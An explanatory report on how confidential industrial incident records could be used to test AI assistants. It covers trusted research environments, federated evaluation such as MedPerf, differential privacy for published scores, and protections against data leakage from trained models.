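Most custodians of incident records would hesitate to lend them to an outside evaluator, but they might let the evaluator bring an AI assistant to the records. Health researchers and statisticians have worked this way for years, in trusted research environments. These are controlled computer systems where approved people analyse data they cannot take away. Staff must check any results before they leave the system.

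### The Five Safes

In early 2003, the board of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) considered a proposal for a secure centre where academics could analyse its microdata (records about individual people or businesses). The thinking behind the plan became the Five Safes, a set of questions for deciding whether outsiders may use confidential data. Statistics New Zealand adopted them first and named them, according to the framework's website, Five Safes. Several British health research bodies adopted them in 2020, according to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*.

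For a test of an AI assistant on refinery incidents, the questions would be:

- People: are the evaluator's staff trained, and what would they lose if they broke their agreement?
- Projects: is testing an AI assistant a proper use of these records, given any purpose limit on them?
- Settings: can anyone copy a record out of the system?
- Data: how much in the records would identify a company or a worker?
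- Outputs: could the published scores reveal anything about one company?

A strict answer to one question can make up for a looser answer to another. A table on a public website must reveal nothing confidential, because anyone can read it. A record can keep much more detail if only three vetted people can open it, on a machine that data cannot leave. The Toledo record, for example, could keep its piping layout. Evaluators would use such an environment mainly for this extra detail.

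*Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, describes access to sensitive data as a legal, technical and statistical problem, but above all a human one.

### One project through OpenSAFELY

In many trusted research environments, researchers view the records through a remote desktop, which displays the screen of a computer elsewhere. OpenSAFELY, which covers the records of family doctors (GPs) in England, does not let researchers see the records at all. The University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine developed it for research on COVID-19.

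Suppose a researcher wants a table of how many people with high blood pressure missed their yearly check in each region. Her application goes first to Oxford's Bennett Institute, which checks that it is complete and that the study is feasible. NHS England, which controls the data, then decides whether to approve it. NHS England charges £25,000 per project, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026).

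If NHS England agrees, she specifies the patients and measurements she needs, and the software generates a dummy dataset with the same structure and made-up values. She uses the dummy data to write her analysis code publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Once the code runs from start to finish and passes the automatic tests, OpenSAFELY runs it on the real records. *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England*, a report on one of the platform's datasets, describes these steps.

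The code produces a table inside the secure system, and staff check it before release. If one region's row showed a single patient, they would tell the researcher to merge regions or blank out the figure. She then publishes the table with the code that made it.

OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of what researchers run. The log shows, for example, that a University of Manchester project on identifying pregnancies in the records started job 26017 at 17:15 on 27 April 2026, and that the job succeeded. The platform's developers acknowledge in *OpenSAFELY* that open code can still be bad code, and they do not require users to have their code reviewed. A few developers with NHS England contracts can still open the tables of records when they need to while building the tools, according to *Ursodeoxycholic acid and severe COVID-19 outcomes in a cohort study*, a study done on the platform.

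The platform's first big study, which Williamson and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020, linked the records of about 17 million adults to nearly 11,000 deaths related to COVID-19. A later study, *Trends in inequalities in avoidable hospitalisations across the COVID-19 pandemic*, covered 23.5 million people. NHS England has approved 200 COVID-19 projects, which have led to more than 90 papers, according to NHS England's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service* (2025).

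In early 2026 the platform opened to research on any health question. More than 80 percent of GP practices had agreed to take part by January, according to the oversight board's notes (OpenSAFELY, 2026). But the NHS contract was due to expire in November 2026, with renewal under way, according to the same notes. The legal basis for the wider service ends on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary changes the date, according to NHS England's *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Pilot Directions 2025* (2025).

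An evaluator could copy only part of this design. OpenSAFELY's data consists of codes and measurements, with no free text, so code that averages blood pressures, for example, can be tested on made-up numbers. An incident record is mostly narrative and logs. Somebody has to read it to choose the moment of decision, remove hindsight and set a reference answer, so the custodian's staff or a few vetted evaluators would have to write the test items inside the environment. After that, the OpenSAFELY method would work well. The developer could get its assistant working on a handful of invented incidents, and the custodian could then run it on the real ones.

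### Why care.data lost the public's trust

In 2013, NHS England announced care.data, a scheme to join up patients' GP and hospital records in a single database. It halted the scheme in 2014 after heavy criticism from groups including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, according to SC Magazine's *NHS England single patient database scrapped*. More than a million people opted out, according to ITPro's *NHS axes care.data scheme*.

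NHS England closed care.data in July 2016, when Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, published a review of how the health service handled patients' data. Her *Data security review* (2016) opens with the sentence "This is a report about trust." The government's statement, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Care.Data Canned* (2016), gave the narrower reason that the opt-out Caldicott recommended went further than the one planned for care.data.

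Most people did not object to research itself. Caldicott found support for using patient data to improve the health service, but also that officials had explained the scheme poorly. The Open Government Partnership's *Trust, Privacy, and Openness in UK Health Reform* adds that the public had little say in the scheme, and that the review confirmed private data had been sold for years.

The two doctors' organisations that criticised care.data now strongly support OpenSAFELY, according to NHS England's leaflet. The design is probably a large part of the reason, because it leaves researchers nothing to copy or sell and lets anyone look up what they did. The pandemic must have helped too, by giving doctors an urgent reason to agree.

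A custodian of incident records would need the same kind of support from unions, plant managers and company lawyers. Before each test, it could publish a notice naming the assistant, the kinds of incident involved and the reason for the test, and give companies time to withdraw their records.

### The missing check at UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. Until 2024, approved researchers could download most of it with the names removed. Since then, nearly all of them have had to work on an online platform, where rules and technical controls restricted the copying of participants' records. But researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

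On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank's investigators found that three listings appeared to offer real participants' data, one covering all 500,000 people (UK Biobank, 2026). In two cases, the hospitals said that somebody not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data before exporting it, and that nobody bought it. Its account relies heavily on what the hospitals said, which it could not verify independently.

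UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone, including thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong. According to its *UKB-RAP*, it planned to reopen in stages from September 2026, with no downloads at first, then a small number of results checked by hand, and automatic checks by early 2027.

The platform had approved projects and signed agreements, but these were of little use once people shared a password. It also kept logs, yet the warning came from outside. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) argue in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight has to continue after approval, and that logs protect people only if some institution is accountable for what happens to the data.

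Checking results by hand is a lot of work for UK Biobank because it has so many users, but an AI test produces very little to check. The evaluator might need a dozen numbers, so the custodian could allow only a fixed table of scores to leave, which a person could read in a minute.

### Europe's secure processing environments

The European Union is writing this approach into law for health data. Under its European Health Data Space, an applicant can seek a permit to work on records inside a "secure processing environment", or submit a request and receive only an anonymised statistical answer, as *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments relating to the secondary use* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) has an article on these environments, and the requirements for them begin to apply on 26 March 2027, according to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space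 is in force*. TEHDAS2's *Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026), from a joint project of European health bodies, is a draft of the technical details.

The request is the better template for testing a commercial product. The evaluator would give the custodian the assistant and the scoring rules, and the custodian would run the test and return only the score. The regulation covers only health data, so companies with incident records would have to agree to a similar arrangement themselves.

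### Bringing in an AI assistant

A checker can usually read a researcher's code, which is a few pages of text, but nobody can tell what an AI model will do by reading its billions of numbers. Environments therefore disagree about whether to let models in. UK LLC (2026), which links data from long-running British population studies, bans researchers from bringing in pre-trained models or weights and from taking any model out, though it says it will probably loosen the rules on what can come in. Under the current rules, an evaluator could not test an AI assistant there. Other British environments are more open to models. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) describes a system for assessing the risk of AI projects and hosting models securely inside.

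A hosted assistant is unsuitable for a trusted research environment because every question would send part of a record outside it. The assistant has to run inside the environment, which requires access to its weights. Developers guard their weights closely, and governments encourage them to. DSIT's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a British research programme on protecting weights, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence think tank RUSI, lists intellectual property theft among the risks of giving outsiders access to models. Secure enclaves might one day let developers lend their weights without exposing them. For now, the practical choice is a model with downloadable weights, even though the refinery's own assistant may run on a different model.

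*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) points out that running a downloaded model on local hardware does not by itself keep data safe. The software that comes with the model, such as the code that loads it, could have a flaw or open a connection. The custodian should block all outgoing connections before loading the model, then test the block by trying to send out a dummy record.

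### A test inside an NHS environment

The British government's AI unit, i.AI, has already tested a language model on confidential records this way. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model could spot unsafe prescriptions among 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The researchers submitted an access request and a data protection assessment, and a local committee gave them access from 8 June to 8 November 2025. The organisations that controlled the data could opt their patients out.

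The team brought in gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released that August, and ran it on two Nvidia H100 processors. The model's task was to determine from each patient's coded history whether anything needed changing and, if so, what to do. An experienced clinician then graded its answers for 277 patients, using a program the team had built to run inside the environment.

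The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83 percent of those who did not. But it got all the problems and the remedy right for only 47 percent of patients. Mistakes about context outnumbered mistakes of fact by six to one. For example, the model treated duplicate prescriptions as errors, although doctors often prescribe two strengths of a drug to make up one dose. Plant operators have many similar habits, and an assistant with only textbook knowledge could easily misread them.

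The codes in the records could not serve as reference answers. The patient's medication changed within three months in 30.8 percent of cases where a medication review was coded as finding a problem, and in 30.2 percent of cases where it was coded as finding none. The team therefore needed the clinician to provide the reference answers.

The environment also limited the evaluation. Only clinicians who already had access could grade answers, so the team used just one, who saw the model's answers while grading and may have been influenced by them. The team lost access less than a month after settling on a final system, which left no time to improve it and test again. An evaluator working with incident records should get a second expert cleared before starting and ask for enough time to run the test twice.

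The two processors were not enough for the largest models. At four bits per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs at least seven H100s. An industry can afford to rent them for a short test, but a custodian used to running spreadsheets and databases would need help to set them up.

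Models inside the environment could also help prepare the test. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) found that models running on local machines did reasonably well at reproducing experts' scripts for preparing population-study data, although people still needed to review the code. Similar models could put several companies' alarm logs into one format.

### When a model learns from the records

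Answering questions does not change a model's weights, so the custodian can delete the model after a test and release only the scores. Training is riskier because it does change the weights. Zhu and colleagues greatly improved a small model by training it on public accident reports, and refineries might want to do the same with pooled confidential reports.

A model trained on incident records may memorise pieces of them and repeat them later. A membership inference attack can also reveal that a particular record was in the training data. The attacker gives the model a passage and measures how well the model predicts it. If the prediction is unusually good, the passage was probably in the training data. A litigant who had heard a rumour about a fire could use this to find out whether the company had recorded one.

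British researchers have worked on this problem for several years. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from the GRAIMATTER project, advises staff who must decide whether a model may leave the research environment. The SACRO-ML software tools attack a model before release so that staff can see what it reveals. Much of the early work dealt with simpler models, such as the decision trees in *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025). TransPECT, a 12-month project with £422,343 in funding, is extending SACRO-ML to language models trained on clinical notes, according to DARE UK's *Research Exemplars*.

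Custodians of incident records are unlikely to have the expertise for this work, which *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls "very much a specialist activity". In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make it manageable with 28 recommendations, each assigned to a role, such as researcher or output checker. They sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. One of their safeguards is to keep the model inside the trusted research environment and let people query it through a controlled system.

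The privacy campaign group medConfidential wants a stricter rule. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers can do all the safety testing inside the trusted research environment and should take out what they learned but never the model. Its main example is Foresight, a model trained on NHS patient records. The group says the team publicised the model's success although no results had passed an output check, and that the project was later paused for breaking the rules.

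This rule would suit an evaluator, who needs only the scores. It would be a real loss for refineries that wanted to train an assistant on pooled records, because they could use the assistant only through the environment. Each refinery could still train one on its own smaller set of records.

### What a score can reveal

Test scores can reveal confidential information. Suppose a custodian tests an assistant on 40 incidents from several companies and reports that it got 30 right. The custodian then learns that company A helped build the assistant, removes A's records, and reports a second result of 29 right out of 39. Anyone can subtract one result from the other, which statisticians call differencing, and learn that company A had one incident in the pool and that the assistant got it right. The damaging fact is that company A had an incident, because a regulator or a litigant may not have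 known this.

Publishing percentages would not solve the problem. The scores would be 75 and 74.4 percent, and 29 out of 39 is the only result on fewer than 40 incidents that rounds to 74.4.

An output checker can compare each new score with earlier ones and refuse to release it if it was calculated from nearly the same incidents as one of them. But the checker cannot control what outsiders already know. If only two companies, A and B, supplied incidents and B knew how the assistant did on B's incidents, B could work out A's results from a single published score.

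Differential privacy is a more general defence. The custodian adds enough random noise to each result that no single record affects it much. A number called epsilon (ε) limits this effect. Changing one record can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.7, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy and more noise.

Epsilon limits how much an outsider can learn about one incident from the published score. Suppose someone knows how the assistant did on the other 39 incidents and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it got incident A right. With an epsilon of 1, seeing the score can make them at most 73 percent sure either way. With an epsilon of 0.1, the limit is about 52.5 percent.

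The noise added to a count usually comes from a Laplace distribution. Its standard deviation is √2 times the most that one record can change the count, divided by epsilon. One incident can change the number of right answers by at most 1, so with an epsilon of 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4 answers, or about 3.5 percentage points on 40 incidents. A score based on so few incidents is already uncertain by about twice that much, so the noise adds little to the total uncertainty.

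Companies want to protect their whole record, not just one incident. If a company supplied ten incidents, removing that company could change the count by ten, so hiding its contribution takes ten times as much noise. With 40 incidents in the pool, that noise has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, which makes the score useless. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points and shows how a bigger pool helps when the assistant scores 75 percent and epsilon is 1.

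| Incidents tested | Uncertainty before any noise | Noise to protect one incident | Noise to protect a company with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The custodian must protect the number of incidents as well as the score. If it published exact totals of 40 and 39, company A's incident would be obvious however noisy the scores were. Using the same number of incidents in every test would avoid this.

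Each new score also uses up some of the protection, because epsilons add up. Testing ten assistants on the same incidents with an epsilon of 1 each gives a total of 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, which is too high a limit to offer much protection. Keeping the total at 1 would require adding ten times as much noise to each score.

The count of dangerous answers is the hardest result to publish with differential privacy, because the evaluator needs to know whether there were none or one, and noise of 1.4 answers hides that difference. For a pool of a few hundred incidents, it would probably be better to publish one overall score per assistant without noise, and show the exact count of dangerous answers only to buyers who have signed an agreement not to share it. Differential privacy makes more sense for a pool of thousands.

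### Showing developers the failures

Developers will want to see the questions their assistant got wrong, because a score alone is little help in fixing it. Normand and colleagues published 45 examples that cover all the kinds of failure they found. Each gives a short description of the patient, the model's advice and what was wrong with that advice. In one, the model told a 27-year-old woman to stop taking her contraceptive pill before she had arranged an alternative.

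A description like that could fit many people among two million adults, but industrial incidents are much easier to recognise. Anyone who worked at the Toledo refinery would recognise a case about two disagreeing gauges on a drum full of naphtha, even if it left out the refinery's name.

The custodian can still give developers useful information, such as counts of each type of error, which are safe to release if the numbers are large enough. A developer who learned that its assistant's errors were mostly about context would know that giving it more manuals was unlikely to help.

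To show the developer a specific fault, the evaluator could write an invented incident designed to expose it. If the assistant relied on a pressure-based gauge after the liquid's density changed, the invented case could involve a different liquid, vessel and kind of plant. The evaluator would run the assistant on this case to confirm that it makes the same mistake, and somebody from the company that supplied the original would check that the original incident could not be recognised. The developer would then get a working example of the fault without seeing a real record.

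Letting the developer's engineers into the research environment to read the real failures is a worse option. They could not take files away, but they would remember what they read, and some may also work with rivals of the company that supplied the data. Real examples should go to a developer only if that company agrees.

### An environment for industrial incidents

The environments described here hold health data or official statistics, and it is unclear whether any trusted research environment holds industrial incident records. The pilot of SafeOCS, the American scheme for reporting offshore near misses, came close to being one, with a secure room and a disclosure board.

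The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which ran the pilot, could build on those arrangements. It would need processors to run a large model and engineers with time to write the test items. It would also have to ask companies for fuller records than most sent to the pilot. A secure environment would give them a better reason to agree.

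## Testing at each company's site: federated evaluation

In federated evaluation, each company runs the same AI assistant on its own records, on computers it controls, and sends back only the scores, which the evaluator combines. Unlike a trusted research environment, this method does not need a custodian to hold everyone's records. Some companies will not send their records to any custodian.

Federated evaluation takes its name from federated learning, in which several sites train a model together without pooling their data. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back for another round. In federated evaluation, the model is finished and nobody changes it. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks, says a complete medical study needs federated learning to build the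 model and federated evaluation to assess it.

A company's lawyers should care whether trained weights or test scores leave the site, because weights trained on confidential records can carry traces of them, while a short table of scores contains far less information. A site can also disconnect from the network while the test runs (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023, *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*). A refinery could disconnect the test machine, run the assistant, and read the results file before sharing anything.

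### How MedPerf runs a test

MedPerf is an open-source platform, maintained by MLCommons, for testing medical AI at many hospitals. Researchers could use it, for example, to measure how well AI models outline brain tumours on MRI scans.

A committee first defines the task by deciding which patients to include, how doctors should label the scans and how to score a model's answers. It also supplies an example model, a program that prepares the data and a program that calculates the scores. Each comes in a container, which bundles software with everything it needs to run on a different computer. Developers package their own models the same way. A model joins the test once it passes a compatibility check and the committee approves it.

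Each hospital runs the preparation program on its own scans to convert them to a common format and look for corrupted files. Its doctors label the scans. The hospital then downloads the models, decides whether they are safe to run, and runs them. The scoring program compares each model's outlines with the doctors' and writes the results to a file. Nobody outside the hospital sees that file until someone there approves it. MedPerf's central server stores and combines the scores and keeps a log of who ran what, but it stores no scans or models. The committee's policy determines who may see the scores.

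The standard procedure also saves legal work. Karargyris and colleagues say that hospitals often need several months to negotiate a data-sharing agreement. Because MedPerf's safeguards are the same each time, participants can sign standard terms instead.

An industrial test could follow the same steps, with process-safety engineers on the committee. The main difference is that, while doctors outline tumours on scans, a refinery's engineers would have to turn each incident record into a test item by removing information known only in hindsight and agreeing on a reference answer.

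### The brain tumour challenge

MedPerf's largest published test took place in 2022. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32 institutions on six continents tested 41 models on data from 2,625 patients. Only five of the models were new entries, and the best of them finished seventh. The other 36 came from a 2021 competition.

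The challenge scored each model on how much its outlines overlapped with the doctors', from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The winning model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, while two doctors outlining the same tumour typically score about 0.83 against each other. But results were worse at several institutions, and the winning model failed badly on some patients even at hospitals that had supplied training data.

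The leading models scored about the same at any given hospital, but their scores varied much more between hospitals. If industrial assistants show the same pattern, a refinery would learn more from testing one good assistant on its own incidents than from reading a ranking of products tested elsewhere.

Zenk and colleagues often could not explain the failures because privacy rules kept the images and patient details at the hospitals. An industrial evaluator would have the same problem, and could learn that an assistant scored 60 percent at one refinery but not why. The committee could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on a list of error types and having each site count them.

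The organisers later inspected scans from 1,201 patients, which 16 institutions could share, and found major errors in the reference answers for 125 of them (10.4 percent). In 43 cases, annotators had mistaken blood for tumour. Leaving out the faulty cases barely changed the results, possibly because the training data contained the same mistakes and the models had learned them.

Checking the cases where a strong model scores worst can find many of these errors with little work. The fifth of patients on whom one such model scored worst contained 54.4 percent of the faulty labels. Engineers could similarly recheck a reference answer whenever a good assistant disagrees with it. They should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the assistant's score but never lower it.

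Setting up the software took several weeks of emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the usual container software, so the organisers converted the models to another format. Technical problems, including incompatible graphics processors, prevented five institutions from running all the models, and the ranking left out four institutions. The computing was quick by comparison, since one processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours. Industrial sites would probably have at least as much trouble with the setup, because many restrict outside software more tightly than hospitals do.

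MedPerf's team also ran four smaller pilots, on brain tumours, the pancreas, surgical videos and cloud computing. Only the surgical pilot used private data. Participants in the challenge and the pilots complained of thin documentation and uninformative error messages. They also said the platform gave so little information about each dataset that organisers had to check by hand whether it suited the test.

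### MedPerf in 2026

MedPerf now has a browser interface for non-programmers. In a follow-up study, seven sites in North America and Europe used it to test a model on 1,568 brain scans, according to MLCommons. The model had been trained through federated learning on 10,208 scans at 53 sites. Evan Calabrese, who led the study, said the sites worked across time zones without significant delays for technical support.

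That is a clear improvement on 2022, though seven sites are easier to organise than 32 and the account comes from an announcement promoting the interface. Keeping the data at the hospitals protects patients' privacy, but the evaluation was not independent, because Calabrese was testing his own team's model.

In August 2026 Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that runs in secure enclaves. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that one model in the brain-tumour work was 95 percent accurate at one institution and 63 percent accurate at another.

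*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) compared MedPerf and 13 other systems against five requirements for federated medical research. MedPerf met one requirement in part and none in full. This makes MedPerf look worse than it is, because the team judged the systems as tools for training models. MedPerf lost marks for security, reuse and traceability largely because it does no training, and Süwer and colleagues accept that its controls are suitable for benchmarking.

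Two of the criticisms do apply to testing. MedPerf has no shared vocabulary for describing data, so whoever sets up a test has to write new preparation code for it. It also has no way to find out, before a test begins, how many suitable cases each site has.

FL-Net, built by Süwer and colleagues, can do both. A researcher asks how many patients meet certain conditions, and each site answers with a rounded count. To protect patients, a site reports any count below 100 as zero by default. In a trial, a site with 95 patients who had returned to hospital within 30 days reported zero. Refineries would need a much lower threshold, since few would have 100 overfilled drums to report. That would make it easier to guess which site had which incidents. All the sites in the trial ran on one server, so the trial did not test FL-Net on the varied systems of real hospitals. A deployment at ten hospitals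 in nine countries is under way.

### Combining the scores

Suppose three companies test the same assistant. It gets 180 of 200 incidents right at company A, 30 of 50 at company B and 4 of 10 at company C. If company i has nᵢ incidents and the assistant gets cᵢ of them right, there are two obvious ways to combine the results from k companies:

Pooled score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

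Site average = (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + cₖ/nₖ) / k

The pooled score is (180 + 30 + 4) / (200 + 50 + 10) = 214/260, or 82.3 percent. The site average is (90 + 60 + 40) / 3, or 63.3 percent. The table adds a second, invented assistant to show that the choice of formula can affect which product looks better.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Company A (200 incidents) | 180 right, 90% | 164 right, 82% |
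| Company B (50 incidents) | 30 right, 60% | 40 right, 80% |
| Company C (10 incidents) | 4 right, 40% | 8 right, 80% |
| Pooled score | 82.3% | 81.5% |
| Site average | 63.3% | 80.7% |

The pooled score is the chance that the assistant is right about an incident picked at random from all 260. Company A supplied 77 percent of them, so the score mostly reflects the assistant's performance there. The site average is the assistant's expected score at a company picked at random from the three, which is more useful to a fourth company deciding whether to buy the assistant, provided it resembles the others. Zenk and colleagues gave each hospital equal weight in their ranking so that the hospitals with the most patients would not dominate it.

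Equal weighting makes the result less certain. With only ten incidents, company C's true rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent. Its score still counts for a third of the average and accounts for about four-fifths of the average's statistical variance.

To estimate how many wrong answers operators will receive, a regulator needs a third calculation, which weights each company's score by how much its staff use the assistant. If operators at A and B each ask 1,000 questions a month and those at C ask 3,000, the first assistant would answer (900 + 600 + 1,200) / 5,000, or 54 percent, of them correctly, which is lower than both of the other figures. This calculation assumes that everyday questions are about as hard as the test items.

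Differences between sites matter for safety because accidents happen at individual plants. An assistant that is excellent at most refineries and poor at one could be more dangerous there than one known to be mediocre everywhere, because the operators there will have heard that it is good. The poor performance would probably come from ordinary differences, such as an older control system, an unusual crude oil or local abbreviations in the shift log.

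The evaluator should therefore publish the spread of scores as well as a combined one, although small counts can reveal which company had which incidents. A low score at one site can be due to chance. An assistant that was right 80 percent of the time at every one of 20 sites, with ten incidents each, would have about an even chance of scoring 5 out of 10 or worse at one or more of them. A low score at a small site is a reason to test more incidents there before concluding anything.

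### Different names for the same incident

One refinery might file an event like Toledo's 2019 near miss under "instrument fault", another under "overfill" and a third under "process upset". A search for overfills would find only the second refinery's record. The committee needs a shared codebook that defines each type of incident and gives examples, and each company has to match its own records to it.

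The codebook only has to cover what the evaluator uses to choose incidents and report results. A language model can read alarm logs in many layouts, unlike a model that reads MRI scans, which needs every image at the same resolution and in the same position. A company should leave its logs as its staff see them, because the language model will have to read varied layouts in real use and converting the logs to a common format would make the test too easy.

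Most of the cost is engineers' time. If matching one record takes ten minutes, matching 300 takes each company 50 hours. Somebody also has to maintain the codebook and settle disagreements. The evaluator can check that companies apply the codebook the same way by asking each to code the same 20 invented incidents.

### Too few serious incidents

The institutions in the brain tumour challenge had an average of 82 patients each. A refinery might have 1,000 incident records from the past ten years, of which only eight are serious. A random sample of 50 would contain, on average, 0.4 serious incidents.

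A better sampling rule is for every company to include all its serious incidents from a fixed period and a random sample of the rest, and to score the two groups separately. Twelve refineries with eight each would supply 96 serious incidents. The evaluator can estimate a score for all incidents by weighting each group by its actual size. If the assistant gets 4 of a refinery's 8 serious incidents right and 45 of 50 sampled from the other 992, the weighted score is (8 × 0.5 + 992 × 0.9) / 1,000, or 89.7 percent. The evaluator should also publish the 50 percent score for serious incidents, because it barely affects the weighted score.

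Each company would have to write 58 test items. At four hours each, that is 232 hours, or about six weeks of one engineer's time. Going back ten years also brings in incidents on equipment the plant has since replaced. No sampling rule can increase the number of serious incidents that have occurred, so the only ways to get more are to recruit more companies or to wait.

### Graders at different sites

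An assistant's written answer about an incident usually repeats details of the plant, so it should stay on site with the record. Local engineers then have to grade it, and engineers at one company may be stricter than those at another. In the example above, company C's 40 percent could mean that the assistant did badly there or that C's graders were stricter.

Cross-grading can distinguish between the two explanations. The evaluator invents 30 incidents, collects the assistant's answers to them, and sends the same answers to the graders at every site. If A's graders accept 27 and C's accept 18, a gap of about 30 percentage points between the two companies' scores could come from the graders alone. The graders then discuss the answers they disagreed about, the committee rewrites the scoring guide, and the graders score a new set of answers. Each round takes a grader two and a half hours at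 five minutes an answer.

Invented incidents will not reveal every local habit. If a plant's staff have drained a vessel by hand for years, its graders may accept an answer that recommends doing so without noticing the danger. An engineer from another company could visit and grade a sample of the real answers without seeing the first grades. This check is more informative but also more expensive, because it requires travel, a confidentiality agreement and a competition lawyer's approval. Ideally, the visitor would come from a company that is not a direct rival.

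The evaluator could also put an AI judge in the scoring container, so that every site used the same grading standard. The judge would make the same mistakes at every site, and engineers would still have to check some of its grades.

### Incidents that companies leave out

A company running the test on its own premises can leave out incidents that it finds awkward. It may do so for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a pending lawsuit, or because it has already bought the assistant and wants it to look good. If company B dropped ten of the twenty incidents that the assistant got wrong, the assistant's score would rise from 30 out of 50 (60 percent) to 30 out of 40 (75 percent).

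The medical systems deliberately let sites withhold data or results. FL-Net lets a site exclude individual patients from a training run, and MedPerf lets a site review its results before deciding whether to send them. Both rules protect privacy, but in a test of a commercial product, MedPerf's rule would let a site suppress a bad score.

The order of the steps can prevent some of this. Before receiving the assistant, each company would number all the incidents that fit the sampling rule and send the evaluator a digital fingerprint of the list, which would expose any later change without revealing the contents. The company could still remove incidents, but would have to report how many and the reason for each. When approving the results file, it could object only to details that might identify someone. The published results would include the number of sites that withheld their scores.

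A company could still leave incidents off the original list, so the evaluator also needs spot audits. An auditor could pick 30 qualifying events from a source that the company did not prepare for the test, such as old alarm logs or maintenance orders, and check whether they are on the list. If the company had left out 10 percent of its incidents at random, the audit would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one omission. At 5 percent, the chance would be about 79 percent.

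An audit might take a few days at each site, and the auditor would see the raw records that the company wanted to keep private. The company might accept an engineer from its insurer as the auditor, since insurers often inspect such plants already. Auditing a few sites chosen at random would cut the cost, and the possibility of a visit would give the others a reason to report honestly.

### Getting the assistant to the site

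Federated evaluation, like a trusted research environment, works only if the assistant can run where the records are. This normally requires a model with downloadable weights rather than a hosted one.

MedPerf's design allows for models hosted by their developer. A small program in the container passes questions to the developer's service. Karargyris and colleagues consider this workable if the service guarantees compliance with health privacy law, but that guarantee would not stop a litigant from asking the developer for a refinery's records.

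The alternative is a private deployment, in which the developer installs the model on computers that the refinery controls. The refinery's records stay at the refinery, but the developer has to trust every participating company with the model's weights. A developer might accept that for one large customer but not for twelve refineries, some of which may never buy the product. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that sending models to test sites creates its own risk, and the 2023 version of MedPerf left model owners mostly responsible for protecting their models.

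The container also has to hold the whole assistant, including its search tools and safety checks, because these can greatly change the results. In the medical AI tests reported in *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025), models alone averaged 54.1 out of 100. Agents built on the same kinds of model, with tools, memory and safety checks, averaged 79.8, though the two groups faced different tasks.

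Every site needs a machine that can run the model, which adds to the cost, whereas a single custodian would need only one. The evaluator could instead prepare one machine and send it from company to company, which would also avoid most of the compatibility problems that Zenk and colleagues had. Each company would keep or destroy the disks before the machine moved on. The companies would have to take turns, and none should connect the machine to its plant's control systems.

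### The reverse arrangement: MedBench v4

MedBench v4, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory runs for Chinese medical AI, keeps its 700,000 test items on a central platform rather than at each institution's site. More than 500 institutions helped refine and check the items. The platform sends the questions to the models but keeps the correct answers on its server.

Developers can either connect a hosted model, to which the platform sends randomised questions over an encrypted channel, or download a set of questions, run the model on their own computers and upload its answers. In both cases the server scores the answers, and an AI judge calibrated against ratings from more than 1,000 doctors marks the open-ended ones. The platform limits how often a developer can submit and changes the questions about every three months, so that nobody can memorise them. It also gives each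 task equal weight, however many questions the task contains, for much the same reason that Zenk and colleagues gave each hospital equal weight.

This design solves several problems with federated evaluation, because one grader marks everything, no site has to install anything, and hosted models can take part. However, developers see every question they receive, which is acceptable for de-identified medical questions but not for a refinery's full records. The download option also relies on developers not to improve the answers before uploading them, which they have no chance to do when a refinery runs the assistant itself.

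MedBench's method would suit the sample of pilots' reports that NASA could hold back for testing, since NASA would publish those reports afterwards anyway.

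## Hiding the data and the model from each other: secure enclaves

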